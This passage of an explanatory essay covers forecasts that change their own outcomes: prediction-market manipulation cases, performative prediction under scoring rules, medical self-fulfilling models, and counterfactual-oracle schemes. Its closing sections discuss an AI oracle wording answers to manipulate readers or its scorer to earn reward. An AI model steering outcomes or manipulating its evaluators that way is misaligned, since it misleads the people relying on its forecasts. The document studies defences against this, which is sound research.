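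In the best-documented case, former US congressman George Santos traded Kalshi contracts on whether he would attend the State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. The law firm Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) sets out the findings of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. Santos began buying "Yes" contracts on 12 February. On 22 February he asked on X which suit he should wear to the speech, the price jumped, and he sold at a profit. The next day he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and about 40 minutes later he began betting that he would not. On the day of the speech he posted that he was watching from an airport, and again sold at a profit.

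Santos settled the case in July 2026. He agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay a penalty of the same size and stop trading on CFTC-registered markets for three years. It was the CFTC's first manipulation case in a prediction market. Kalshi later banned him for life. It also acted against two candidates who had bet on their own campaigns (Allyn, 2026, *Former Congressman George Santos has been banned from Kalshi for life*).

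The CFTC based its charge on Santos's control over the event and on posts designed to move the price. It did not need to prove that he missed the speech for the money, although he stood to gain from missing it once he held the "No" contracts. He could profit from both rises and falls in the price because he could sell before the event. A forecaster who makes one scored report and waits for the outcome cannot do this.

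### Inside knowledge is a different problem

In several other cases, people knew something about an event but did not cause it. Akin Gump describes allegations that a soldier used classified information to trade on the removal of Venezuela's president, and that a Google engineer used internal search data to trade on the company's "Year in Search" rankings. In August 2026 the CFTC ordered a former White House teleprompter operator to pay $172,000 over trades on words in speeches (The Block, *Former White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for Kalshi trades*, 2026).

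Inside knowledge is often an advantage for someone designing a reward. A company runs an internal market because its staff know things that its managers do not. When the use of inside knowledge does harm, it does so by breaking a duty to whoever owns the information, and that duty has nothing to do with scoring rules. A forecaster's influence over the outcome is a problem even when everybody's information is public.

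US law treats forecasters who can influence an event differently from those who only have private information about it. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, distinguish "informational risk" from "structural risk", which arises when people trade on events they might influence. They explain that the CFTC's main anti-fraud rule forbids trading on private information only when the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. The law firm Akin Gump points out that people cannot misappropriate their own plans, which is presumably why the CFTC charged Santos with manipulation.

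Kalshi's rules go further than the law and treat private information and influence on the outcome separately. Its *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2026) against the trader Artem Kaptur cites Rule 5.17(y), which bars insiders with private information from trading. Rule 5.17(z) bars anyone with any influence on the outcome, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence".

Kalshi's influence rule let it punish Mark Moran without showing that his bets had affected his decision to run for office (*Notice of Disciplinary Action*, 2026). In November 2025, Moran placed ten orders in a market on who would run for office, where he was one of the listed names. He announced a Senate campaign in January 2026 and six days later made two trades on who would win the nomination. Kalshi suspended him for five years, fined him $6,229.30 and demanded any profits.

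In June 2026 the CFTC also proposed a rule that would prohibit sports contracts on a single pitch or foul, on injuries, and on refereeing decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration unveils new prediction market regulations*. The rule would generally still allow contracts on final scores, which the CFTC considers safer because "no individual participant has determinative capacity to affect settlement", as quoted in DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming, Draws Line on Micro-Bets*.

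### Choosing between exclusion, smaller stakes and aligned payment

Exclusion suits a public exchange because it has plenty of other traders and no preferred outcome to align anyone's pay with. But the rule is hard to apply consistently. Read literally, Rule 5.17(z) would bar voters from any market on their own election. It also doesn't stop people from changing an outcome without trading, since the Coinbase executive could have said the words without placing a bet. Enforcing the rule also requires the exchange to know who its traders are. In June 2026, Kalshi began requiring proof of employment from traders in sensitive markets, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets as sports contracts stay*.

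Excluding people who can influence the outcome loses more information inside a company, because the people building a product usually know most about when it will be ready. Limiting their stakes lets them take part. This works well when sabotage is difficult or expensive, but even a small stake can be enough to motivate someone when the action takes almost no effort, as may be true of saying a word on a call or staying away from a speech. Smaller stakes also weaken the incentive to gather information. The limit has to cover everything a person could win from the same action, including bets on related questions and bets through friends.

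Aligned payment preserves both the forecasters' knowledge and their motive to learn more. It requires a principal who knows which outcome is better and can tell a finished launch from an unfinished one. It costs more the more people receive it, so a company can save most of the money by reserving it for forecasters who can influence the outcome.

Suppose only five of the 100 employees in the earlier market can affect the launch date. The company can keep those five out of the market and pay each the Brier score plus the bonus of 1, which at £100 per unit comes to at most £500 for all five. The other 95 can trade in an ordinary market that costs the company at most £25. The maximum total is then £525 instead of £20,025. This arrangement depends on the company correctly identifying who can affect the launch and on the five not trading through colleagues.

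## Forecasts that change the event by being published

Suppose a website publishes the probability that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. People are more willing to back a campaign that looks likely to succeed, so a high forecast brings in pledges and makes success more likely. The forecaster can influence the campaign only through the report, unlike an employee who sabotages a launch and can still report its new chances accurately. The most accurate report may therefore differ from the one that earns the highest reward.

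### Response functions and fixed points

If the forecaster publishes p, the event's true probability after the audience reacts is f(p), where f is the *response function*. If nobody reacts, f is constant. A forecast p is accurate after publication if f(p) = p, and such a forecast is called a *fixed point*.

Economists worried about such forecasts long before anyone studied them with scoring rules. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, studying prices, and Herbert Simon, studying election forecasts, answered that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.

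For a yes-or-no event, the graph of f has the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. Accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The graph starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, on or below it. Because f is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal at some point, so at least one forecast is accurate once published. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem proves the same result for more than two outcomes.

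The argument fails if f jumps. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a threshold. Suppose a school tutors every student whose forecast chance of graduating is below 60%, and that a given student has an 80% chance with tutoring and a 50% chance without it. A forecast below 60% makes the true chance 80%, and a forecast of 60% or more makes it 50%, so no forecast is accurate. Under the Brier score, the best report in whole percentages is 59%, which is 21 points too low.

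Researchers disagree about how often real responses jump. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel, who concluded in 1995 that the continuity assumption conflicts with what we know about societies and that the 1954 result rarely applies. A large audience may smooth the response, since people who act at different thresholds do not all change their minds at once. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

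Randomizing can help when there is no fixed point. If the school's forecaster publishes 59% for a random third of such students and 60% for the rest, 60% of the whole group graduate, close to the average forecast of about 59.7%. Perdomo proves that a randomized forecast can always be calibrated to within any chosen margin, no matter how f jumps.

Calibrated forecasts can score badly. In Perdomo's example, the event's probability is always one percentage point away from the forecast: one point higher if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower otherwise. Mixing forecasts of 50% and slightly over 50% is almost perfectly calibrated but scores about −0.25, practically the worst score possible in this example. A forecast of 0% or 100% is also off by one point, but it scores −0.01.

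### The best report under the Brier score

In the crowdfunding example, suppose the response function is

f(p) = p* + a(p − p*), with p* = 0.6.

The number *a* measures how strongly the audience reacts. If *a* is 0.25, publishing a forecast ten points above 60% raises the campaign's true chance by 2.5 points. For any *a* below 1, the only fixed point is 60%.

An accurate report of 60% has an expected score of −0.24. If a = 0.25, a report of 65% has an expected score about 0.0013 higher. It raises the true probability to 61.25%, which lowers the entropy by 0.0027 and raises the expected score by the same amount. The report is also 3.75 points above the true probability, which lowers the expected score by 0.0014. The forecaster gives up some accuracy to make the event more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call improving a score through better accuracy *learning*, and improving it by making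 the event more predictable *steering*.

To find the best report for any a, write the expected score as

S(p, f(p)) = −p² + 2p·f(p) − f(p).

Its slope is

2(f(p) − p) + a(2p − 1).

The first term is the effect of the report on accuracy. The second is how much more the forecaster scores if the event happens than if it doesn't, 2p − 1, multiplied by the rate at which the event's probability changes with the report. At the fixed point the first term is zero and the second is not, so a small exaggeration raises the expected score. This happens because the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error, while the event's probability moves in proportion to the report.

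Setting the slope to zero gives p − f(p) = a(p − ½). Since p − f(p) also equals (1 − a)(p − p*), the best report is

p = p* + a(2p* − 1) / (2(1 − 2a)).

This holds for a below one half, as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. When p* = 0.6, the formula reaches 100% at a = 4/9, and the best report stays at 100% for all larger a. When a is above one half, the expected score is convex in p, so the best report is always either 0% or 100%.

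| a | Best report | True probability after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 61.25% | −0.239 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | −0.232 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | −0.200 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 90% | −0.100 |

Researchers call the report with the highest expected score *performatively optimal*. At a = 0.5, that report is a 100% chance of success, although one campaign in five will fail. With a stronger response the error shrinks again, because the actual chance of success rises closer to 100% and the forecaster cannot report more than that.

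The direction of the error depends on which side of 50% the fixed point lies. If p* were 40%, the best report at a = 0.25 would be 35%. If p* were exactly 50%, an accurate report would be optimal for any a below one half, because a forecaster who reports 50% gets the same score whether or not the event happens. The formula also covers self-defeating forecasts, for which a is negative. Suppose backers think a campaign that looks safe doesn't need their money, and a = −0.5. With p* at 60%, the forecaster does best by understating the campaign's chances at 57.5%, which raises the true probability to 61.25%.

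A principal who knows how strongly the audience reacts (a) can estimate the error from the report alone. For any report p strictly between 0% and 100%, the error is a(p − ½). For example, if a = 0.25, a published forecast of 65% is 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 points too high. This correction fails at 100%, because forecasters facing different situations may all report 100%.

When the outcome responds only weakly to the forecast, the logarithmic score gives almost the same result as the Brier score. At a = 0.25, the best report under the logarithmic score is 64.6%. At a = 0.5, it is about 82%, with a true probability of 71%, while the best report under the Brier score is 100%. The logarithmic score keeps the forecaster away from 0% and 100% because the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite.

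### Why accurate reports are almost never optimal

Oesterheld and colleagues show that changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem. For any strictly proper rule and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the event's probability can depend on the published forecast in such a way that p is the only accurate forecast, but another forecast has a higher expected score.

The proof starts from an audience that makes every forecast come true, so that f(p) = p. All reports are then accurate, and the forecaster prefers whichever has the highest G. Since G is strictly convex, some other report p′ scores strictly higher than the chosen fixed point. The proof then weakens the audience's reaction slightly, so that only the chosen fixed point remains accurate. This makes p′ slightly inaccurate and lowers its score slightly, but if the change is small enough, p′ still scores higher than the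 fixed point.

They also prove that such cases are the rule. Repeating the calculation above for any smooth G and f gives the condition

(p − f(p)) · G″(p) = f′(p) · G′(p),

where G″ is the curvature of G. At a fixed point the left-hand side is zero, so a fixed point can be optimal only if f′(p) or G′(p) is also zero there. Either a small change in the forecast must have no effect on the event at that exact point, or the forecaster must happen to have no stake in it. If nature draws a smooth response function at random, from a distribution that gives no special weight to particular values or slopes, the probability of such a coincidence is zero.

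The theorem doesn't apply to forecasts that nobody reacts to, where f′ is zero everywhere, or to reports of exactly 0% or 100%. It also doesn't give the size of the errors, and a forecast that barely changes the event's probability will be almost accurate.

### How large the error can be

The same condition limits the error. If L is the steepest slope of f, then for a yes-or-no event the best report satisfies

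|p − f(p)| ≤ L · |G′(p)| / G″(p).

The forecaster gains from misreporting in proportion to the stake, |G′(p)|, and loses in proportion to the curvature. Rescaling the rule multiplies both by the same factor, so it doesn't change the error.

For the Brier score, the ratio of stake to curvature is |p − ½|, which is at most one half, so the error is at most L/2. For the logarithmic score, the error is at most about 0.22L. With L = 0.25, these limits are 12.5 points and about 5.6 points, and some responses reach them. For example, if the fixed point is 83⅓% and a = 0.25, the best report under the Brier score is 100%, while the true probability is 87.5%, which is 12.5 points lower. In simulations of linear responses, Oesterheld and colleagues found that both limits are exact for slopes up to one half.

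If L is below 1, the best report p also lies within a limited distance of the fixed point p*. That distance is at most the error |p − f(p)| plus the distance from f(p) to p*, which is at most L times the distance from p to p*. The distance from p to p* is therefore at most the error divided by 1 − L, a bound that becomes useless as L approaches 1.

An example based on theirs shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose f rises with a slope of 0.97 until it reaches its fixed point at 80%, then stays flat. A report of 80% is accurate and has an expected Brier score of −0.16. A report of 0% leads to a true probability of 2.4% and an expected score of −0.024, the highest available. This report is almost accurate, but it makes a likely event very unlikely.

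### Rules that keep the error small

For yes-or-no events, a principal can make the error as small as desired by choosing a G whose slope is always small compared with its curvature, such as the exponential G(p) = e^(Kp)/K. Its slope is e^(Kp) and its curvature is K times as large, so the error is at most L/K. A principal who expects L to be at most 0.25 and wants an error of at most one percentage point needs K = 25. In the crowdfunding example with a = 0.25, this lowers the best report from 65% to 61.3%, and the true probability is 60.3%.

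The difficulty with this rule is that the cost of a misreport of a given size is proportional to e^(25q), where q is the true probability. If misreporting by one point costs the forecaster a penny when the truth is 10%, the same misreport costs nearly £5 million when the truth is 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that an AI model trained with such a rule may predict much worse at some probabilities than at others.

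No other formula avoids this. To keep the error below ε against every response with slope L, the slope of G must grow at a rate of at least about L/ε times its own size, so it grows exponentially. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for all proper rules, including those with kinks. The unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even if the principal only cares about probabilities between 25% and 75%.

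The exponential rule is more practical when the principal can confine the question to a narrow range of probabilities. Between 55% and 65%, the penalty for a misreport varies only by a factor of 12. The rule is also more practical when influence is weak, but then the Brier score may be good enough, since its error is at most 2.5 percentage points when the slope is 0.05.

The exponential rule strongly rewards influence, even where it makes reports accurate. Raising the event's probability from 60% to 70% multiplies the honest expected score by 12. A forecaster who could also promote the campaign in private would have a strong reason to do so. The principal can reverse the curve, but that rewards the forecaster for making the campaign fail. Where f has several fixed points, the forecaster also has a reason to prefer one over the others.

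### Three or more outcomes

With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error as small as the principal wants. A forecaster can then misreport in directions that don't exist for a yes-or-no question.

In an election between A, B and C, a forecaster whose score will be higher if A wins can improve A's chances by reporting that B and C are closer than they really are. A's opponents want to unite behind the stronger rival, say B, and the false report makes it harder for them to coordinate. The forecaster can do this by moving a few points from B to C, without exaggerating A's chances.

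To deter this, the forecaster's stakes would have to change quickly as the report shifts probability between B and C. In the yes-or-no case, forecasts can move along only one line, and the exponential rule makes the stakes change quickly along it. With three outcomes, G is a surface over a triangle of possible forecasts, and the stakes at each point are in the direction in which G rises fastest. Along a contour line, where G is constant, that direction turns only as fast as the contour bends. A contour that encloses a large part of the triangle cannot bend sharply everywhere, so the direction of the stakes must turn slowly along some of it.

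Oesterheld and colleagues find a slightly curved stretch of contour on any such surface of expected scores. They then construct a response function under which misreporting along that contour moves the true probabilities toward higher expected scores. Steeper payments do not help, because they increase the gain from this shift as well as the penalty for misreporting.

The unavoidable error is at least proportional to L when L is small, but the constant in the proof is only about 0.013. For a response with a slope of 0.1, the proof therefore shows only that the error is at least a little more than a tenth of a percentage point. The theorem rules out a perfect rule, but one with tolerable errors may still exist. A principal who needs greater accuracy has to change the question, for instance by asking for the conditional forecasts that Boeken and colleagues study, or have the forecaster choose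 a report as if it had no effect on the outcome.

Errors under the Brier score can be much larger than this minimum. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated random worlds with five possible outcomes. For each outcome, they drew a random set of true probabilities that would hold if the forecast put all its weight on that outcome. For any other forecast, the true probabilities were an average of the five sets, weighted by the forecast. They generated 1,000 worlds, abandoned 52 because the computation took more than 120 seconds, and found the best report in the other 948.

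| Euclidean distance from the best report | Mean | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the true probabilities after publication | 0.100 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| To the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

Moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another gives a distance of 0.1. On the same scale, the error in the crowdfunding example is 0.053 at a = 0.25 and 0.283 at a = 0.5.

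The size of the error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even spread (0.41) than with the steepest slope of the response (0.31). This fits the yes-or-no case, where the stake grows as the forecast moves away from 50%. The averages apply to cases where a forecast can shift the odds a great deal, since the five sets of probabilities are unrelated. Most public forecasts probably have much less influence.

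### Adding an audit

A principal could also combine a proper scoring rule with the kind of audit described earlier. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Alan Chan assumes that the expected audit cost is zero for an honest report, meaning one that gives the event's probability before the forecast has any effect, and rises smoothly as the report moves away from that probability. In the version of the model that Chan calls *drift*, the event's probability moves part of the way from its original value, p*, towards the forecast, as in the crowdfunding example.

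Suppose the expected audit cost is (k/2)(p − p*)². The best report under the Brier score becomes

p = p* + a(2p* − 1) / (k + 2(1 − 2a)),

provided that k is greater than 4a − 2 and the result lies between 0 and 1. With k = 2, the audit costs as much as the Brier score charges for the same misreport when the forecast has no influence. At a = 0.5 it brings the best report down from 100% to 65%, and at a = 0.25 from 65% to 61.7%.

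A larger penalty brings the report closer to 60%, but no finite k makes it exactly 60%. Chan proves that the same holds for every strictly proper rule in the model, unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. The expected audit penalty is flat at the honest report, so a small exaggeration adds almost no penalty, while the gain from moving the event starts immediately. The proof depends on this smoothness. If the expected penalty instead rose by a fixed amount for each point of misreporting, honesty could be optimal. In the crowdfunding example with a = 0.25, an expected penalty of 0.05 × |p − p*| is enough.

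Constant pay does work with the smooth audit, because the forecaster then has no stake in the event. In effect, the audit scores the forecast against an auditor's finding, which publication cannot change, rather than the outcome. The argument holds for any response function and any number of outcomes. The audit also gives the forecaster a reason to investigate, since a better-informed report is less likely to incur the penalty. But the auditor has to know roughly what the original probability was, and Chan concedes that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the true one.

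A principal who can't audit would need to know how the audience reacts to forecasts before choosing the ordinary rule that distorts reports least. Chan compared the quadratic, spherical and logarithmic scores numerically and found that none was consistently best under drift. Under *reversion*, an extreme forecast pulls the event's probability back towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. In this case, the quadratic and spherical scores kept reports closer to the original probability than the logarithmic score did. Forecasters also overstate the probability of likely events under drift but understate it under reversion.

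Under reversion, the auditor must also choose which probability to check. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of winning before any forecast appears. Constant pay with Chan's audit rewards a report of 80%. But publishing that forecast lowers the candidate's chance to 69%, so readers who trust it overestimate the chance by 11 points. To reward the fixed point of about 73% instead, the auditor would have to compare the forecast with the candidate's chance after publication, which requires estimating how voters reacted to the forecast.

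## Asking questions the forecast cannot affect, and measuring its influence

A forecast that nobody reacts to needs no special scoring rule, so a principal should measure a forecast's influence before adopting a remedy. Past forecasts and outcomes are not enough, because crowdfunding campaigns with high forecasts would succeed more often even if no backer read the forecasts. To measure the influence, the principal has to choose at random what to publish.

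### Publishing at random

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) turns this idea into a test for yes-or-no forecasts. The principal tosses a coin for each case, publishes "yes" or "no" accordingly, and waits for the outcomes. A chi-squared test then checks whether the event happened more often in one group than chance would explain. At the usual 5% threshold, the test should wrongly report influence about one time in twenty when the forecast has none.

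They also estimate how many cases the test needs. If s is the sum of the event's probabilities in the two groups and d is the difference between them, each group needs about

N = 3.84 · s(2 − s) / (2d²).

A test needs few cases to detect strong influence. If the event has a 30% chance after one forecast and a 70% chance after the other, 12 cases per group are enough. If the crowdfunding website instead publishes either 50% or 70% at random, and backers react with a strength of a = 0.25, the true chances are 57.5% and 62.5%, and the website needs about 740 campaigns per group. Even then, the test detects the influence only about half the time, because the formula puts the expected result exactly on the threshold. An 80% chance of detecting it takes twice as many campaigns.

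Detecting influence is also easier than measuring it. With 740 campaigns per group, an estimated influence of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.5. Under the Brier score, a forecaster facing a fixed point of 60% does best to report 60% if the true influence is 0 and 100% if it is 0.5.

Gower-Winter and Krempl found no dataset collected to study this kind of influence. For most of their experiments, they added simulated influence to six public datasets, including one about Kickstarter campaigns. They also used real data from the online fashion shop ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the forecast and a click as the outcome. Position significantly affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several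 sizes to see how often the test would report influence.

| Sample size | Men's data | Women's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| 100,000 | 52.3% | 1.6% |

The effect in the men's data was tiny and clicks were rare, so the test detected it only half the time even with 100,000 cases. When Gower-Winter and Krempl balanced the data so that clicks and non-clicks were equally common, the test detected the effect in 23.4% of samples of 1,000, and the false alarm rate in the women's data stayed between 3% and 6% at all sample sizes. Calling the women's results false alarms assumes that position had no effect there, and the evidence for this is the same test on the full data. The case study is also better evidence about the test than about published predictions, because a jacket's position on a page is not a forecast that anyone reads.

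A significant result shows that forecasts have influence, but a non-significant result does not rule this out. For example, a high forecast might attract backers to one kind of campaign and put them off another, leaving the average unchanged.

Random forecasts also mislead the people who read them. Withholding some forecasts at random avoids this, and it measures the effect of publishing a forecast compared with publishing nothing. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for medicine, using the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Doctors who use a risk score give aspirin to the women with high scores, so fewer of these women fall ill. A new model fitted to the resulting records would underestimate their risk. If a random group of women receives no score, their records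 show the risk under ordinary care.

Those women also lose the benefit of the score, so the practice looks unethical. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives leave the score inaccurate for everyone. Under their assumptions, the total harm from withholding can grow as slowly as the two-thirds power of the population. At that rate, a population 1,000 times as large suffers only 100 times the harm, whereas a score that stays biased does some harm for every patient who receives it.

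### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Hospitals often skip such experiments and check only whether a model's predictions stay accurate once doctors use it. This check cannot show that the predictions are harmless, because a forecast at a fixed point is accurate however strongly it affects the outcome, and it may have made the outcome worse.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the side effects are unpleasant. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves the treatment for patients with good prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the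 patients who would have benefited and keeps treating those who gain little.

Suppose half the patients have slow tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of the other half, who have fast tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without. Average survival was 50% when the hospital treated everyone and is 40% under the new policy.

The model looks better than before. Medical researchers often measure *discrimination*, the chance that a model gives a higher survival forecast to a random survivor than to a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the two groups of patients has widened. The average Brier score also rises, from −0.24 to −0.22, even though the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. If the hospital refits the model to its new records, the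 prediction for this group falls to 20%. The model is then perfectly calibrated and its score rises to −0.20, but the hospital still withholds the treatment that would have helped these patients.

Comparing calibration before and after deployment is more informative than measuring it only afterwards, because a model that is well calibrated after deployment could have helped patients, harmed them or made no difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study models with a single yes-or-no feature, in hospitals that previously treated either everyone or no one. They prove that if such a model was calibrated on the old records and is still calibrated once it decides who gets treatment, it has not changed outcomes, because any change in treatment affected only patients for whom the treatment does nothing. A loss of calibration is therefore a possible sign of influence, though a change in the mix of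 patients could also cause it.

Useful forecasts can also look inaccurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital. A high-risk prediction prompts follow-up care, the patient recovers at home, and the prediction counts as an error. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might withdraw a model that was helping patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors get the model and comparing outcomes for the two groups' patients. This shows whether using the forecasts helps patients, which accuracy scores cannot show.

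### Forecasts conditional on the reaction

If a forecast influences an event only by prompting a reaction, the principal can ask for a separate forecast of the event under each possible reaction. Climate scientists do this when they predict temperatures under several scenarios for future pollution.

Boeken and colleagues work out when such forecasts have a fixed target. Someone who already knows the reaction must learn nothing more about the outcome from the forecast. The forecast may therefore affect the outcome only through the reaction, and no hidden cause may affect both the reaction and the outcome. The principal also has to observe the reaction to know which forecast to score.

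Their example is a forecast of Covid cases. Suppose cases surge unless the government orders social distancing, and the government orders it whenever the forecast chance of a surge is above 50%. A forecast above 50% prevents the surge and a forecast of 50% or less allows it, so no single number is accurate. Two conditional forecasts, a 100% chance of a surge without distancing and a 0% chance with it, are accurate whatever the government does.

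They also prove that this separation is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists when the principal knows only which things can affect which. Whenever the forecast can affect the outcome other than through the reaction, the proof constructs a world in which every forecast is wrong. In the Covid case, households might stay at home of their own accord if any part of the forecast calls a surge certain, and go out otherwise. A surge is then certain only when no part of the forecast calls it certain, so every forecast is wrong. Without separation, correct forecasts may still exist, as they do when the audience responds smoothly, but they are not guaranteed.

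If the condition is too coarse, the forecast can still affect the outcome. Suppose a forecast is conditional on the government not ordering distancing, but households still respond to it, and the chance of a surge is 90% minus half the forecast. The forecast is then performative, with a fixed point of 60%, but the best report under the Brier score is 57.5%, just as it was for backers who neglect campaigns that look safe. A similar problem arises if the condition specifies only whether the government orders distancing, and a gloomier forecast leads it to set stricter rules.

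Problems from hidden causes are harder to spot. Suppose the government orders distancing if the forecast is gloomy or if confidential hospital data are alarming. If distancing follows a cheerful forecast, the hospital data must have been alarming and many cases are probably on the way, whereas if it follows a gloomy forecast, the data may have been fine. The expected number of cases under distancing therefore depends on the forecast, even though the forecast affects cases only through the order.

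Recording more details of the reaction helps, but the number of forecasts grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no details give 1,024 combinations, and the principal can score only the forecast for the combination that occurs. Boeken and colleagues concede that the separation may be hard to justify in practice. A principal can test it by varying forecasts at random and checking whether the published forecast affects the outcome among cases with the same reaction. Even where the separation holds, scoring only the forecast for the reaction that occurs can reward an expert for steering the principal's decision.

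### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a scheme that prevents a forecast from affecting the outcome it is scored on, without listing how people might react to it. The paper considers a very capable AI system that can only answer questions but might word its answers to manipulate readers. Usually, people read the answer and the system receives a reward of zero. With a small probability ε, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automated scorer waits for the outcome and rewards the system according to a proper scoring rule.

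Let q₀ be the event's probability when nobody reads the forecast. A report of p has an expected reward of

ε · S(p, q₀) + (1 − ε) · 0.

The report cannot change q₀, because the forecaster is scored only when nobody has read the report. On all other occasions, the report may greatly change the event, but the reward is always zero. Under any strictly proper rule, the forecaster therefore does best by reporting q₀ honestly, and it gains no reward by influencing readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward.

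This protects the principal only against influence through the report. An employee who can delay a launch would still gain by delaying it, because the delay changes the outcome even when the company scores a forecast that nobody has read.

The scheme gives the principal a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate how this differs from what happens after publication, using a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changes the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, publishing a prediction of 6 raises the profit to 7.8. A published prediction for this company would be accurate only if it were 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. During training, the network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published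 ones.

An investor in these companies would want to know what will happen when people read the forecast, but someone who needs a warning usually wants to know what would happen if nobody read it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and whose doctor treats more heavily the higher the score. A score of 30% might prompt just enough treatment to bring the risk down to 30%. A score of 50% would be wrong because the doctor would respond to it by treating the patient, but the doctor would learn from it how much the patient needs treatment. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will not come true because people act on them.

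The scheme uses up a lot of questions. If ε is 1%, a principal who asks 1,000 questions can score only about ten of them, and a run of 100 questions has a 37% chance of including none that can be scored. To keep the incentive for accuracy as strong as if every forecast were scored, the principal has to multiply the score by 100, which makes the forecaster's reward vary much more. Judging forecasters also takes much longer. Suppose events have a 70% chance, one forecaster always says 70% and another always says 80%. Under the Brier score, the average gap between them reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 scored events, or 34,000 questions. Raising ε to 10% cuts this to 3,400 questions, but the principal then has to make one decision in ten without a forecast.

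*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are withheld only inside the world model that the AI system uses to plan, so people can read every real answer. The answers are then only as good as the model's predictions of what happens when nobody reads them, and there are no real withheld cases to check those predictions against.

### Objections to withholding forecasts

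A principal who loses one forecast may ask someone else. The original forecaster can anticipate this and will then predict what happens when people read the second forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the question again. The same problem arises when several forecasters work on a question at once and each has a separate 1% draw. When one forecast stays hidden, people will almost certainly read the others, and the forecasters could influence events for one another's benefit. A shared draw that hides all forecasts on the question together would prevent this, but it requires cooperation between principals who may be competitors.

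A forecaster who expects to answer more questions next month could also use the forecasts people read today to make next month's events more predictable. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming that their system cares only about the reward for the current question and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. A company cannot arrange this for an employee, and rewarding a trained AI system one question at a time doesn't guarantee that it will care only about the current one.

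The report might also manipulate the person or system that computes the score. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* discusses the reply that a secure automated system should do the scoring, and that the AI system should learn nothing from cases where people use its answers. But automated scoring limits which questions can be asked. For example, a forecast of whether a new drug will work can be scored only if someone tests the drug without having seen the forecast.

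For AI systems, the scheme is close to ordinary training practice. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes it as supervised learning in which a random draw picks the training cases. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* makes a related proposal, in which people label a small random share of live cases and train the system on them. The draw takes place after the system has answered, so the system cannot behave better only on the cases chosen for training.

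### Outcomes settled before anyone can react

The simplest way to stop readers from changing an outcome is to forecast so short a time ahead that they can't act. Boeken and colleagues cite Bracher and colleagues' 2021 study of Covid forecasts for Germany and Poland, which used short horizons for this reason. Many of the cases that doctors will report next week come from infections that have already happened, so a new public health measure can do little about them. Short horizons don't help with a bank run, which can be over within hours, and they give the principal less time to prepare.

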